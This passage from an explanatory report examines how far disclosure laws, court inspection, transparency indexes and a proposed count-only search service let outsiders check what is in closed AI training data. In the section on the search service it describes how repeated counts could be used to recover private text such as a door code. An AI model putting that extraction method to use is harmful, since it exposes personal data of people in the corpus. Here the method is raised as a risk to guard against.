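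EU disclosure doesn't necessarily show whether developers removed test questions from the training data. The summary's questions about data processing cover copyright opt-outs and illegal content, and OpenAI's answers for Astra don't mention test questions. Even a perfect decontamination record wouldn't show where an explanation came from, because developers who filter out test questions have no reason to filter out a good explanation of, say, why ice floats.

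### Disclosure laws, court inspection and transparency scores

Four kinds of disclosure, serving purposes that range from protecting copyright to comparing companies, give outsiders some information about closed training data. The question here is whether any of them would let someone look up a particular explanation in that data.

#### The EU's training-data summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Regulators gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

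The Commission requires developers to list the main websites they crawled, meaning the top 10 per cent of domain names by the amount of content taken. They don't have to identify individual works or the exact mix of sources. They must list private datasets only if these are already publicly known, and they need to disclose little about licensed data. The Commission's AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but not whether a particular text was in the training data.

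Compliance began slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI in January 2026. It scored five documents from other developers on 242 criteria. The summary for the Swiss Apertus models scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. A similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33 and 25 per cent.

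A high score doesn't mean that outsiders can search the training data. Bria 3.2 scored 87 and 95 per cent, partly because its developer reported using only licensed data, and the form requires little information about licensed data. Outsiders can look up a text in Apertus's training data because its developers published it, which the law doesn't require.

More summaries appeared as enforcement began. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports average grades of about C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. No developer had named the websites it crawled. In late August, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

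OpenAI published its summary for Astra on 2 September. It describes websites only by category, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", and names one dataset, Common Crawl. OpenAI doesn't specify which of Common Crawl's dated versions it used, and the AI Accountability Lab found the same omission in most summaries. Knowing the version would let someone search the right crawl for an explanation, but a match wouldn't show that the page had survived OpenAI's filters.

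The closest substitute for searching closed training data is to ask the developer. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest who ask whether they trained on protected content from a particular website. A textbook publisher could ask about its own site, but the answer wouldn't have to identify a specific page, such as one on floating ice. A reader who was only curious about an explanation might not qualify to ask.

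#### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the volume of data, and any use of personal information or synthetic data, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law. Sokhansanj notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their disclosures.

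xAI sued to block the law. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued, because the company had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and in July CAIDP expected a ruling later in the year. But even if California wins, a list of datasets won't let anyone look up an explanation.

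#### Inspection in copyright suits

A court can give the parties to a lawsuit access to the training data. In the New York Times's case against OpenAI, the company let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search its data on two virtual machines. In November 2024, lawyers for the Times and other newspapers told the court they had spent over 150 hours searching.

This kind of search could find a particular explanation, but only the parties to a lawsuit can run it, and confidentiality orders usually limit what they may publish. The parties are also likely to search for the works in dispute rather than the source of a physics explanation that a user received.

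European courts may get broader powers. According to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026), the European Commission consulted until 3 November 2026 on options including court-ordered disclosure, independent audits and a rebuttable presumption of use. Under this presumption, a court would assume a developer had used a work unless the developer proved otherwise. The court could then decide a lawsuit without anyone finding out what was in the corpus. The Commission hasn't said which options it prefers.

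#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. Its 2025 edition covered 13 developers, including Chinese companies for the first time. Its researchers also ask companies to clarify their practices, which may encourage them to disclose more. A score can show that one company describes its data more fully than another, but it doesn't give access to the data.

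### Why developers keep their data closed

Competition is the reason developers give most openly for keeping training data closed. In its lawsuit, xAI calls training datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The European Commission partly accepts this argument, and designed its summary so that developers don't have to reveal exactly how they select and combine their data.

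Developers probably also keep training data closed to limit their legal exposure, though critics say this more plainly than developers do. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that companies became more secretive to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability. A searchable corpus would make it much easier for authors to discover that a company had used their work.

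Privacy is a reason not to publish training text even if a company isn't worried about competition or lawsuits. Anthropic acknowledges in its notice on model training that it may incidentally process personal data about people who aren't registered users of its services. Publishing conversations that users allowed a company to train on would expose far more than they agreed to.

### A search service that returns only counts

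A developer could keep its corpus private but let people submit a phrase and learn how many times it occurs. Infini-gram already counts phrases in trillions of tokens within a fraction of a second, so exact search would not be the main obstacle. Users could check the service by submitting some sentences that are certainly in the corpus and some they had just invented.

Counts alone can leak private text. If a document contains someone's four-digit door code, an attacker could search for the words before it followed by each of the 10,000 possible codes, and see which search returns a count above zero. The same method could recover a whole passage, one word at a time. A developer could limit the number of searches and hide counts below ten, but hiding low counts would also hide the single copy of a lecturer's unusual derivation. Counts are most informative for rare explanations, since almost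 any large corpus will contain the standard ones.

The service would protect most of the details that matter to competitors, but it would increase a company's legal risk, because publishers could look up sentences from their own books. A company worried about lawsuits would probably not offer the service unless a law required it or limited how people could use the results.

Counts of exact matches would also miss reworded explanations. To find these, an independent auditor could search the full corpus for passages with the same meaning, read the closest ones, and publish only whether any gave the same reasons in the same order. The auditor could also report which stage of training a match came from, without quoting it. This audit would cover unpublished solutions and model-written explanations as well as web pages, as long as the developer handed over all the training data.

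### From small open models to large closed ones

Without access to the training data, the main evidence about closed models comes from studies of open ones. Most of the studies that searched training data or retrained models used models with at most 32 billion parameters, trained on at most about 6 trillion tokens. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and the company's summary doesn't give the number of parameters.

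The limits of the search methods apply fully to larger models, because they don't depend on model size. Evidence that something can happen in a small model also applies reasonably well to larger ones. If small models can learn content from rewordings without memorising the original text, larger models probably can too.

Rates are much less likely to carry over. In the tests with novels, the larger Llama 3 model copied text nearly exactly about 50 times as often as the smaller one. But the answers to factual questions appeared among the most influential documents less often for the larger Command R model than for the smaller one, and a fixed number of copies left a weaker trace when the corpus was bigger. Commercial models are larger and have larger corpora, so it's hard to predict even whether they recite explanations more or less often than the models researchers have studied.

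Some experiments avoid the problem of unknown training data by adding new data to a finished model. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, whose original training data is closed, on duplicate murder mysteries. The versions trained with and without duplicates started from the same weights, so anything the model had already learned about the mysteries affected both. The gains were close to Olmo 3's, which is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to one open model. But the experiment can't show how many duplicates Qwen's original training data contained.

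Researchers could test these trends at a larger scale on the largest K2 Horizon model, which has 375 billion parameters and published training data. They could repeat the comparison between copy counts and loss without retraining the model, and check whether its explanations match its training data more or less often than those of smaller models in the same family. The results would be a better guide to commercial models of similar size, except where those models learned from purchased solutions or private conversations that have no equivalent in the open data.
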